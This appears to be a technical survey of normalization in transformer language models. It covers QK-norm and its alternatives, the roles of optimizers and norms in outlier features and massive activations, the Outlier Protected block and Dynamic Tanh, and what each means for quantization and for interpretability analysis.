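Some large models use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which saves memory by storing one compressed vector per token instead of full keys. QK-norm seemed incompatible with MLA because computing a key's root mean square appeared to require the full key. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used QK-Clip instead. After each training step, it checks the largest logit $S$ that each head has produced since the previous step and computes

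$$c=\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{S}\right),$$

where τ is a threshold such as 100. In ordinary attention, it then multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt c$. If the largest logit is 400, c is 0.25 and both sets of weights shrink by half.

Anson and Aitchison's method, QuacK, controls how fast the attention logits change by setting the learning rate of a head's query weights in inverse proportion to the size of its key weights, and vice versa. They compared QuacK with QK-norm and QK-Clip in models with about 1 billion parameters, trained for 5,000 steps. With ordinary attention, QK-norm reached a slightly lower loss than QuacK, though QuacK trained about 10 percent faster. QK-Clip was unstable at the highest learning rate, 0.03.

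*QK-Normed MLA* then showed that QK-norm does work with MLA. The model can absorb the gains into other weights and store a single number for each key, its inverse root mean square, next to the compressed vector. Generating text took less than 2 percent longer. In models with 400 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, QK-norm gave a lower training loss than QK-Clip and a higher average score on eight benchmarks (46.3 against 44.8 percent). At a deliberately high learning rate of 0.02, training diverged after 884 steps with QK-Clip but not with QK-norm. These are small models, though, and Moonshot used QK-Clip successfully in a far larger one.

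QK-Clip and QuacK act only during training, so the finished model has ordinary attention. QK-norm stays in the model, so anyone who studies its attention has to account for the extra divisors.

### The input norm's divisor cancels

One consequence of QK-norm simplifies the analysis. Let x be a token's stream vector and r the number by which the module's input norm divides it. If $W_Q$ is the query matrix with the input norm's gain folded in, the query is $q=W_Qx/r$. Its root mean square is $\mathrm{RMS}(W_Qx)/r$, so

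$$\frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}=\frac{W_Qx/r}{\mathrm{RMS}(W_Qx)/r}=\frac{W_Qx}{\mathrm{RMS}(W_Qx)}.$$

The divisor r cancels for both queries and keys, so the attention pattern would be the same if the input norm didn't divide by it. This assumes that the query and key projections have no biases and ignores the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. A researcher who only wants to know where a head attends therefore doesn't have to freeze the input norm. The values still pass through that norm, so its divisor affects what the head writes to the residual stream.

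### Two new divisors in every logit

QK-norm replaces the cancelled divisor with others. Leaving out position for now, the logit between tokens i and j is

$$\text{logit}_{ij}=\frac{x_i^{\top}M\,x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}\;\mathrm{RMS}(W_Qx_i)\;\mathrm{RMS}(W_Kx_j)},\qquad M=W_Q^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q\odot\gamma_k)\,W_K .$$

The numerator is a bilinear form, meaning it is linear in each token's vector when the other is held constant. All its weights, including the gains, fit into one matrix M. *QK-Normed MLA* uses this algebra to save memory. The same algebra also gives researchers what they need, which is one matrix per head, one number per query and one number per key.

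An ordinary Pre-LN logit is also divided by two numbers, the root mean squares of $x_i$ and $x_j$. These are the same for every head in the layer, and the normalized vectors always have the same length before the gain, so the weights show how large a logit can get. With QK-norm, multiplying $W_Q$ by ten does not change the logits. Each head has its own divisors, which depend on how much of a token's vector lies in the directions that the head reads.

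QK-norm mixes features that would otherwise be separate. In a head with two dimensions and gains of 1, suppose one feature of a token contributes (2, 0) to its query. The normalized query is (1.41, 0), and its logit with the normalized key (1.41, 0) is 1.41. Suppose a second feature then adds (0, 6), which is perpendicular to the key. The query becomes (2, 6), the normalized query becomes (0.45, 1.34), and the logit falls to 0.45. Without QK-norm, and with the input norm frozen, the second feature wouldn't have changed this logit.

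A query's divisor is the same for every key, so it makes the head's attention sharper or flatter without changing which token ranks first. A key's divisor differs from token to token and can change the ranking. Comparing two keys for the same query therefore requires the keys' divisors but not the query's.

### Reading query-key circuits from weights

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed studying a head through the product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$, called its query-key circuit. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses this product to split ordinary attention logits into interactions between features. The product's rank is at most the head dimension, so a head compares tokens along relatively few pairs of directions. Singular value decomposition finds such pairs and gives the strength of each.

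The query-key matrix M was difficult to interpret even without QK-norm. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) reports that Millidge and Black used singular value decomposition to find interpretable directions in other weight matrices, but the method failed on query-key circuits. With QK-norm, M still shows which directions a head compares and how strong one pair is relative to another. Its absolute strengths are no longer meaningful, because two heads can have exactly the same attention even if one has an M ten times larger. To predict the size of an attention logit, a researcher has to run the model on text and record the divisors used to normalize the queries and keys.

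Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate pairs of entries in each query and key, add another complication. The numerator then contains a rotation $R(\Delta)$ that depends on the distance Δ between the tokens:

$$x_i^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_q)\,R(\Delta)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma_k)\,W_K\,x_j .$$

With rotary position embeddings, each head has a different query-key matrix for every distance between tokens. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so the divisors stay the same. But the two gain vectors no longer combine into one, because rotation mixes pairs of entries that may have different gains. The MLA version of QK-norm normalizes the rotated and unrotated parts separately, so the logit becomes a sum of two terms with their own divisors.

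Researchers have handled RoPE's rotation in different ways. *On attention heads and bilinear forms* (2026) studies 9,512 heads in 14 models. For models with RoPE, it reports each head's matrix only at a token distance of zero. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents ACC++, which combines biases and RoPE into a single matrix per head, while the method's predecessor needed a separate matrix for each position. On a model with QK-norm, ACC++ would still need each prompt's normalization divisors.

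Some weight-only measurements should survive QK-norm because the divisors cancel. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how strongly a head can respond to position by comparing the part of its matrix that changes with distance to the part that doesn't:

$$\rho=\operatorname*{mean}_{\Delta=1,2,4,\dots}\frac{\|W_Q^{\top}(R(\Delta)-I)W_K\|_F^2}{\|W_Q^{\top}W_K\|_F^2}.$$

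Bento used ρ, which can be computed without running the model, to predict which heads are induction heads. These heads continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head attends to B when A appears again. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with a lower ρ behaved more like induction heads (rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74). The ten strongest induction heads in each model were among the 30 percent of heads with the lowest ρ. These models don't use QK-norm, but QK-norm would divide both parts of the matrix by the same numbers, so ρ should still apply once the gains are folded in.

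### Fewer outliers in small models, massive activations in Qwen3

*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested whether QK-norm reduces outliers in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. Vemula averaged each channel's absolute activation over all tokens, then divided the largest average by the median. In the 290-million-parameter model, QK-norm lowered this ratio from 28.3 to 6.8, at about the same validation loss.

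Vemula's main experiment tested whether outliers arise because the residual stream has to serve as both working memory and final answer. It gave the model a scratch stream, which modules could write to and erase from, and a protected stream, which only accumulated information and was the only one connected to the unembedding. The table shows the results for the larger model. Start-token concentration is the size of the most prominent channel at the first token divided by its size over all tokens.

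| Design, 290 million parameters | Outlier ratio | Start-token concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Pre-LN with QK-norm | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected stream | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected stream, stronger penalty on writing to it | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The protected stream also developed an outlier, in the same channel as the scratch stream. Penalizing writes to the protected stream concentrated the outlier even more on the first token. Vemula concludes that the model needs such a feature and rebuilds it wherever the output is read. QK-norm was a simpler way to shrink the outliers. Neither change affected how well the models tolerated having their weights stored in 8 or 4 bits.

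However, these outliers barely resemble massive activations. A concentration of 1.01 in the Pre-LN model means the most prominent channel was about as large at the first token as elsewhere, so it is an outlier feature rather than a massive activation. Even a concentration of 4.69 is tiny compared with the spikes in Llama. Vemula also trained each design with only one seed. The 290-million-parameter models had a higher perplexity (about 56) than the 160-million-parameter ones (about 41), which suggests that the larger models needed more training.

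Qwen3 also has QK-norm, yet its 8B and 14B models have massive activations at nearly every first token. The way Vemula measured outliers may partly explain the difference. A spike of 3,000 at one token in a 2,000-token text raises the channel's average by only 1.5, so a model could have a low ratio and still have a massive activation. Qwen3 is also much larger and was trained for much longer.

Another explanation is that spikes still help create attention sinks in Qwen3. QK-norm fixes the length of the nearly constant key that Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced to spikes but leaves its direction free, so heads can still learn queries that align with it.

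This makes one of the 7B results harder to interpret. In the model with QK-norm and an output norm but no input norm, the largest activation was only 92. Sun, Canziani and colleagues take this to confirm that spikes mainly serve to influence queries and keys. But the input norm's divisor cancels under QK-norm, so a spike would produce the same constant key with or without the input norm. The difference more likely comes from the values. Without an input norm, a spike would reach the value vectors at full size, and attending to the first token would no longer be harmless. The output norm also limits spikes, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

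### What the length of a key can express

Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Without QK-Normalization*, argue against fixing the lengths of queries and keys because both lengths carry useful information. A longer query sharpens its token's attention. A longer key raises its token's score for queries that point towards it and lowers that score for queries that point away. The gains can't restore this information because they are the same for every token.

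In a Pre-LN model, the input norm has already removed the length of the stream vector, so a key's length reflects how much of the token's normalized vector lies in directions that the head reads. QK-norm removes this information. A token with almost nothing in those directions still gets a full-length key, much as an output norm in Peri-LN enlarges even a very small update.

To preserve the information without letting the logits grow, Tao and colleagues proposed QK-MAP. It first passes the module's input x through sines and cosines with learned frequencies,

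$$\Phi(x)=\big[\cos(W_px+b),\;\sin(W_px+b)\big],$$

and then computes the query and key from Φ(x) with ordinary weight matrices. Every sine and cosine pair satisfies sin² + cos² = 1, so the length of Φ(x) is constant, but its entries still change when x gets longer. The main experiments also add a small learned multiple of x. The table shows validation loss.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Standard attention | QK-norm | QK-MAP |
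|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190 million | 2 billion | 4.19 | 4.10 | 3.98 |
| 370 million | 4 billion | 3.54 | 3.52 | 3.45 |
| 760 million | 8 billion | 3.16 | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | 3.09 | 3.09 | 3.07 |
| 7 billion | 20 billion | 2.89 | 2.90 | 2.86 |

QK-MAP had the lowest loss at every size, though its lead over QK-norm shrank from 0.12 to between 0.02 and 0.04 in the three largest models. Each result comes from one seed, and the 7B model was trained on fewer than three tokens per parameter. The learning rates were at most 0.0006, so the comparison barely tests the instability at high learning rates that QK-norm is meant to prevent. QK-MAP also puts a nonlinear function before the queries and keys, which alone might lower the loss, and the experiments don't include another nonlinear function for comparison.

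To test whether models use key length, Tao and colleagues swapped the lengths of keys between different texts in the 190-million-parameter models. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and 0.194 with QK-MAP, but by only 0.0001 with QK-norm, because their version of QK-norm normalizes all heads together and leaves almost no differences in total length to swap. When they swapped lengths within each head, the QK-norm model's loss rose by 0.628. The model had learned to use the remaining length differences, which come from how a key's total length is divided among the heads. This supports their view that key length is useful. They didn't test the version that normalizes each head separately, which Wortsman and colleagues found to work better.

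In their 7B models, QK-norm didn't remove attention sinks either. On texts of 512 tokens, the first token received 3.9 percent of attention on average with standard attention, 4.2 percent with QK-norm and 3.4 percent with QK-MAP. Evenly spread attention would give the first token 1.3 percent.

Govindarajan and colleagues' method, QUEST, normalizes only the keys. This prevents a token from attracting attention everywhere by having a long key, while still letting the length of each query affect how sharply its attention is focused. In a small vision transformer, QUEST classified 73.4 percent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 72.6 percent for standard attention and 71.6 percent for the form of QK-norm used in ViT-22B. In Tao and colleagues' 190-million-parameter language models, however, QK-norm did best, with a perplexity of 111.8, compared with 116.1 for QUEST and 122.8 for standard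 attention.

Circuits would be easier to read from the weights with QUEST than with QK-norm, because QUEST adds only the key's divisor to the logit formula. They would be harder to read with QK-MAP, which puts sines and cosines between the residual stream and the query and key weights. The logit is then no longer a bilinear form in the two token vectors, so no single matrix describes what a head compares.

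## LayerNorm, RMSNorm or neither: experiments on outlier features

Transformers develop outlier features with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, and in both Pre-LN and Post-LN. In controlled training runs, the presence of norms affected outliers more than the type of norm did. Adam also produced much larger outliers than several other optimizers. In 2025, a team in South Korea changed the optimizer, norms and embeddings together, and their language model developed almost no outliers when trained on a trillion tokens.

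### Why no channel should stand out

The equations of a transformer give little reason for a few channels to be special. Every module reads the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. If R is a rotation of the d-dimensional space, a module that reads the vector x through a matrix W gets the same result from the rotated vector Rx once R is undone inside the matrix:

$$Wx=(WR^{\top})(Rx).$$

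Rotating the whole stream and correcting the matrices this way produces a model with the same outputs, but each channel is now a mixture of the old ones. A random rotation would spread a value of 100 in one of 1,280 channels into values of about 2.8 in all of them. The model with one huge channel is one of countless equivalent models, so training should rarely produce it by chance.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) of Anthropic tried to find out why the residual stream has a privileged basis, meaning one whose axes differ systematically from random directions. Their models had 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those channels had values above 6.

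Their test was the kurtosis of the entries in a single token's vector, averaged over many tokens. The entries of a randomly oriented vector look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The trained model was far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activations brought the value almost exactly to 3. (The kurtosis that He and colleagues use compares whole channels and has a minimum of 1, so the two scales aren't comparable.)

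### How suspicion fell on Adam

LayerNorm breaks the rotation symmetry because mean subtraction singles out the all-ones direction and the gain scales each channel separately. Elhage and colleagues removed both effects by training a model with RMSNorm and a single learned gain for the whole vector. This model performed as well as the original and had outliers at least as extreme.

Rounding error was another possible cause, since computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But when the team rotated the weights of a trained model, its loss of about 3.02 hardly changed. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the modules. One model used the same rotation for all modules, and the other used a separate rotation for each read and write. Both trained as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was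 almost exactly 3.

In the model with a shared rotation, the outliers reappeared when the team viewed the residual stream in the coordinates that the modules use. With separate rotations, they almost disappeared even in the modules' coordinates. Outliers therefore depend on the coordinates in which the model stores its weights, and they become large only when many layers share those coordinates.

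That left Adam as the strongest suspect. For each weight w, it keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of the squared gradient, and updates the weight by

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where η is the learning rate and ε a small constant. If the gradient for two weights is (4, 3), ordinary gradient descent moves them in proportion to 4 and 3, but Adam's first step moves both by the same amount. If the coordinates were rotated so that the first axis pointed along the gradient, the gradient would be (5, 0) and Adam would move exactly along it. The choice of axes therefore changes Adam's path, but not the path of gradient descent.

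Elhage and colleagues identified Adam as the cause by ruling out other candidates, but they didn't train a model without it. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) later did so in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, training a 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so it is not a practical alternative. The model was also tiny, so the result may not hold at larger scales.

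### Removing the norms

Elhage et al. changed the kind of norm but never removed it, while He et al. did both. They compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and an RMSNorm without learned gains in 130-million-parameter models trained on code. All three produced outliers in Pre-LN, and outliers also appeared in Post-LN. The RMSNorm without gains had the highest kurtosis, so outliers don't require the large gains and biases that earlier work had found in BERT.

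Removing the norms is harder to test fairly, because an unnormalized transformer usually trains badly. He and colleagues therefore designed the Outlier Protected (OP) block, which replaces the main benefits of the norms by other means:

$$h=x+\beta\,\mathrm{Attention}(x),\qquad x_{\text{next}}=h+\beta\,\mathrm{MLP}(\alpha h).$$

No norm acts on the input of either module, and the model has no final norm before the unembedding. The factor β is smaller than 1 and scales down each module's output. Growth of the residual stream has a similar effect in Pre-LN, because it makes each module's output smaller relative to the stream. Without norms, a module's output grows with its input, so growth can compound. If every module returned a vector as long as its input and perpendicular to it, the stream's squared length would double at each sublayer, and after 64 sublayers the stream would be $2^{32}$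 times its initial length. With β = 1/√64, it would be only about 1.6 times its initial length.

The attention module uses QK-norm to prevent entropy collapse, which is more likely without an input norm. An optional constant, α, scales the input of the MLP's nonlinear function to a suitable size. With ReLU the block doesn't need α, because doubling the input of ReLU doubles its output.

The OP block matched Pre-LN on a dataset of books. The table shows perplexity after training on 3.3 billion tokens (4.2 billion for the largest model).

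| Parameters | Pre-LN | OP block |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 320 million | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.9 | 13.9 |

The losses also stayed close when He and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 90 billion tokens, and the OP model's kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout training. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis averaged over layers exceeded 600 with Pre-LN and peaked below 10 with the OP block, again at nearly the same loss. The 7B models were trained on only 6 billion tokens, so the 1.2B run is better evidence that the block still works in longer training.

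Without QK-norm or a substitute, the block performs worse or fails to train. In 320-million-parameter models, perplexity rose from 16.2 to 16.6, and training worked only with an attention implementation that subtracts the largest logit before the softmax. At a lower, stable learning rate, perplexity was 17.4. In the 130-million-parameter models, attention entropy collapsed and training failed. Capping the logits with a tanh function also prevented the failure, but the models learned somewhat more slowly than with QK-norm.

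### Which change reduces outliers

He and colleagues also changed the Pre-LN block into the OP block one step at a time. The table shows the highest kurtosis reached during training, measured at the input of the second layer, with the standard deviation over three seeds. All norms are RMSNorm.

| Norms on module inputs | Smaller module outputs (β) | QK-norm | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (Pre-LN) | no | no | 131.8 ± 21.2 |
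| All | yes | no | 46.4 ± 14.0 |
| All | yes | yes | 12.7 ± 10.2 |
| Queries, keys and values | yes | yes | 11.8 ± 8.0 |
| Values only | yes | yes | 6.4 ± 1.3 |
| Queries and keys only | yes | yes | 2.5 ± 0.9 |
| Queries and keys only | yes | no | 64.0 ± 49.5 |
| None (OP block) | yes | yes | 4.3 ± 1.5 |

Smaller module outputs and QK-norm together account for most of the fall in kurtosis, cutting it from 131.8 to 12.7 with every original norm still in place. A model with few norms but no QK-norm had a kurtosis of 64. Removing norms is therefore only part of why the OP block works.

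Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. QK-norm cancels the divisor of any norm before the queries and keys, so the last row can compute the same functions as the row with norms on queries and keys plus QK-norm, yet their kurtosis values are 4.3 and 2.5. The rows with 11.8 and 6.4 can also compute the same functions as each other. Even allowing for this noise, a norm before the values or the MLP seems to increase outliers, since the three QK-norm models with such a norm all have a higher kurtosis than the two without one.

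He et al. suggest that these norms are harmful because they make a module's output independent of the residual stream's magnitude. They don't prove this, and the explanation is incomplete because the model with a kurtosis of 64 has no such norm.

### Similar tokens allow large channels

He and colleagues also found that kurtosis is mathematically related to how similar the tokens' vectors are. Take n tokens with d channels each, and rescale all values so that their mean square is 1. Let $c_{ab}$ be the dot product of tokens a and b divided by d, and $f_{ij}$ the average product of channels i and j over all tokens. Dividing their identity by $n^2d$ gives

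$$\mathrm{Kurt}+\frac1d\sum_{i\neq j}f_{ij}^2=d\cdot\operatorname*{mean}_{a,b}\,c_{ab}^2 .$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens are. It equals d, the maximum kurtosis, if all tokens are identical. If they are perpendicular and equally long, it is only d/n, which is too small to allow large outliers in a long text. Similar tokens allow high kurtosis but don't guarantee it, because correlations between channels can make up the rest of the left side.

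In an example with two tokens and two channels, if both tokens are (1.41, 0), the right side is 2 and kurtosis is also 2, its maximum. If both tokens are (1, 1), the right side is still 2, but kurtosis is 1, its minimum, and the correlation between the channels accounts for the other 1. The second pair is the first rotated by 45°. Rotation doesn't change how similar the tokens are, but it determines whether that similarity appears as one large channel or as many correlated ones.

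With Adam, kurtosis and token similarity rose and fell together. In a 1.2-billion-parameter Pre-LN model, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where token similarity was highest, averaging above 0.8. Shrinking the module outputs in this model lowered token similarity and cut peak kurtosis by a factor of ten, but raised perplexity by 0.2. Putting a final norm back into an OP model raised both kurtosis and token similarity in the last few layers. With optimizers that don't favour the stored axes, however, token similarity was higher than with Adam and kurtosis was much lower, because the channels became correlated instead.

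This largely resolves the disagreement between Elhage and colleagues, who concluded that LayerNorm did not cause the outliers, and He and colleagues, who found that removing norms greatly reduced them. Both can be right if norms make tokens more likely to share a strong common direction and Adam aligns that direction with a few channels. He and colleagues themselves attribute extreme outliers to the combination of Pre-LN and Adam.

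### Optimizer settings and 8-bit quantization

Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced outliers in He and colleagues' small models without slowing training. Increasing ε, which makes Adam's steps depend less on each weight's own gradient history, had the same effect.

In a separate analysis, they split each step's effect on the fourth power of the activations into terms proportional to the learning rate η, to η² and to higher powers. The η² term can never be negative, and in Pre-LN runs without momentum it caused most of the increase in the fourth power, which helps explain why high learning rates are harmful. With Adam's usual momentum, the η term dominated, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to normal training.

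Changing the optimizer had a larger effect. Shampoo estimates how the gradients of different weights vary together and uses this to set the axes for its updates. SOAP rotates the gradient to Shampoo's axes, applies Adam there, and rotates the update back. In Pre-LN models, both optimizers greatly reduced outliers, even with the norms still in place.

To test the practical benefit, He and colleagues trained 125-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens, then rounded their weights and activations to 8 bits. The table also includes gated attention, an earlier remedy from Bondarenko and colleagues. The SOAP runs used no dropout and a higher learning rate than the Adam runs shown here.

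| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before | Perplexity at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | Adam | 25.6 | 16.00 | 63.4 |
| Pre-LN | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | Adam | 4.5 | 15.63 | 16.2 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| OP block | Adam | 3.6 | 15.64 | 16.01 |
| OP block | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

The OP block with SOAP barely degraded when quantized, while Pre-LN with Adam became nearly unusable. Changing only the block or only the optimizer prevented most of the degradation. SOAP also improved perplexity before quantization in all three architectures, so the gap between 14.87 and 63.4 reflects both better training and greater tolerance for rounding.

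Kurtosis distinguishes good from bad cases here, but it doesn't rank the bad ones. In two other Pre-LN runs with Adam, the model with a kurtosis of 61.4 had a perplexity of 59.0 at 8 bits, while the model with a lower kurtosis of 43.6 had a perplexity of 216.2.

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) found an even weaker link between outliers and quantization damage at 4 bits. They trained models with the OLMo 2 architecture to the same loss with six optimizers. As in He and colleagues' experiments, higher learning rates increased outliers. But models trained with Shampoo had the highest max-median ratio and usually tolerated quantization best, while those trained with Muon had the lowest ratio and tolerated it badly. At 1.5 billion parameters, average accuracy after quantization was 63.9 percent with Shampoo, 62.5 percent with Adam and 47.8 percent with Muon.

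Vlassis and colleagues explain that outlier measures describe the rounding error at one layer but not how errors from earlier layers grow on their way to the output. It may also matter that they measured outliers after the last layer, where He and colleagues had found similar kurtosis in Pre-LN and OP models. Low kurtosis there is weak evidence about earlier layers.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

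Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, kept the Pre-LN design and removed other sources of privileged channels. They replaced Adam with Muon, which treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. If the singular value decomposition of the gradient is $G=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, the update is approximately

$$U\Sigma V^{\top}\;\mapsto\;UV^{\top}.$$

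Muon sets all singular values of the update to 1, and rotating the gradient just rotates the update. Using Muon for the large embedding matrices as well would slow training further, so Park and colleagues trained those with Adam. To spread out any outliers this creates, they added a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the unembedding. Both can be multiplied into the embeddings after training. They also gave each RMSNorm a single gain, as Elhage and colleagues had done.

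The table shows Llama-style models with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over ten benchmarks, before and after quantizing the weights, activations, and stored keys and values to 4 bits.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Score before | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 29.0 |
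| Muon for embeddings as well | 361.35 | 41.0 | 26.3 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, single gains | 66.69 | 41.8 | 36.4 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, embedding matrices | 703.23 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| Muon, Adam for embeddings, both changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 |

Muon alone barely reduced outliers, so Adam's updates to most weights can't be the only cause in a model of this size. Replacing separate channel gains with a single gain had little effect on outliers in Elhage and colleagues' Adam-trained models, but combining this change with Muon cut excess kurtosis by 96 percent. This suggests that separate gains and Adam can each create privileged channels, and that removing one has little effect while the other remains.

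Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full method on a trillion tokens, which was about 2 percent slower than training with Adam. At 4 bits, this model scored 35.7, while a counterpart trained with Adam scored 26.5 and was close to random guessing on several of the tests. They haven't tested larger models.

The Muon-trained model had no massive activations but still had attention sinks. In the Adam-trained model, most tokens other than the sink had strongly negative attention logits. The Muon-trained model's logits were more balanced, though the sink's were still higher than the rest. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so a head can concentrate its attention on one token without extreme values.

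Another approach is to accept outliers and compensate for them. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that the largest activations move between channels early in training and later settle in a few. The paper's method corrects the rounding errors in those channels and keeps the most sensitive operations at higher precision. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model with linear attention, this cut the loss penalty of 4-bit training from 0.94 to 0.58 percent.

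### Outliers as a volume control

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that outliers are useful to the models that have them. An outlier raises RMSNorm's divisor, which shrinks the other channels. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has a root mean square of 1, but (10, 1, 1, 1) has one of 5.07, so its last three channels shrink to about 0.2. If the gain of the first channel is 0.005, that channel almost vanishes from the output. The model can then use the first channel to set the strength of the others.

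In a model from the Qwen team at Alibaba, most normalization gains were near 1, but the outlier channel had a gain as low as 0.004. The team also trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens to test what happens when models can't produce outliers.

| Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Activations capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Activations capped at 10 or 100 | – | diverged |
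| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, activations capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

PreAffine multiplies each channel by a learned constant before the norm, so a moderate activation can have the effect of a large one. GatedNorm uses a small network after the norm to compute a factor between 0 and 1 for each channel. Either method lets the model adjust the strength of its activations without extreme values in the residual stream.

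The benefit was larger in a model with 24.6 billion parameters, of which 2.7 billion are active for each token. After 500 billion training tokens, GatedNorm raised the model's average benchmark score from 52.7 to 54.8, and its score at 4 bits from 50.9 to 53.4.

Qiu and colleagues call rescaling through outliers essential for stable training. Their results support this for standard Pre-LN models, but the OP block is a counterexample to the general claim, because it matched Pre-LN at 1.2 billion parameters without any norms on the stream that an outlier could use for rescaling. In their own experiments, models with gated attention also trained with activations capped at 10, and the loss was only 0.003 higher. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge not knowing why models need such rescaling.

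### What the unnormalized block offers analysis

The OP block also removes most of the shared divisors that make Pre-LN models hard to take apart. If $w$ holds the input weights of one MLP neuron and $f_k$ is the output of an earlier module k, the neuron's input before the nonlinear function is

$$\alpha\,w\cdot x=\alpha\,w\cdot h_0+\alpha\beta\sum_k w\cdot f_k .$$

Each earlier module contributes a fixed amount, whatever the other modules do. Researchers can also fold α and β into the neighbouring matrices.

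The values in attention are linear in the stream too, so once the attention pattern is fixed, a head's output is an exact sum of contributions from earlier modules. Without a final norm, the output logits are also an exact sum of module contributions, so direct logit attribution needs no frozen divisor. The QK-norm divisors and the softmax still make the attention pattern nonlinear, and the MLP is still nonlinear.

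He et al. designed the Outlier Protected block for quantization and didn't test whether it makes circuits or features easier to find. Reducing outliers doesn't by itself remove the normalization terms that researchers have to freeze when they analyze a model. Outlier-Safe Pre-Training keeps every RMSNorm divisor, and GatedNorm gives researchers more to freeze than an ordinary norm does because it adds an input-dependent factor for each channel.

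## Dynamic Tanh and Derf: replacing normalization with a pointwise function

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) and its successor Derf replace each norm with an S-shaped function that acts on every channel separately. Like the Outlier Protected block, they remove the shared divisor, but they leave the rest of the architecture almost unchanged. In the first experiments, language models with DyT matched those with RMSNorm at up to 70 billion parameters. Most comparisons from 2026 are less favourable, and the S-shaped function creates its own problems for analysis.

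### Straight lines that form a curve

The idea for DyT came from plots in *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For LayerNorm layers from three trained transformers, the plots show each entry's value before normalization against its value afterwards, leaving out the gain and bias. In early layers, the points lay close to a straight line. In many deeper layers, they formed an S-shaped curve much like tanh, which is almost linear around zero and levels off at −1 and 1.

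The S-shaped curve is surprising because LayerNorm only subtracts one number and divides by another, which puts each token's points on a straight line with slope 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the token's entries. A token with extreme entries has a large σ and therefore a flatter line. Points far from zero come only from such tokens, while points near zero also come from tokens with steeper lines, so together the points trace an S.

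About 99 percent of the points were in the nearly linear middle of the curve, and the extreme ones came from a few channels. Zhu and colleagues suspected that normalization layers matter mainly because they squash these extreme values. One of the three models classified images, one processed speech and one generated images, so the observation didn't come from language models.

### One curve for every channel

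DyT applies the curve directly:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_i=\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i .$$

Each DyT layer learns a single number α, shared across all channels and tokens, and the usual gain and bias for each channel. The table compares DyT with RMSNorm on a moderate vector and an extreme one, with α set to 0.5, gains to one and biases to zero.

| Input | RMSNorm | DyT |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −1, 1) | (1, 1, −1, 1) | (0.46, 0.46, −0.46, 0.46) |
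| (100, 1, −1, 1) | (2.00, 0.02, −0.02, 0.02) | (1.00, 0.46, −0.46, 0.46) |

Raising the first entry to 100 makes the other three outputs fifty times smaller under RMSNorm but leaves them unchanged under DyT. Unlike RMSNorm, DyT is sensitive to the vector's overall size, so doubling every entry changes its output.

Liu, Ullah and Kumar (2026), in *LENS*, write RMSNorm and DyT as a factor times x plus an offset. For RMSNorm, the factor in channel i is $\gamma_i/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$, which depends on the whole vector. For DyT, it is $\gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)/x_i$, which depends only on the channel's own value and is roughly $\gamma_i(\alpha-\alpha^3x_i^2/3)$ near zero.

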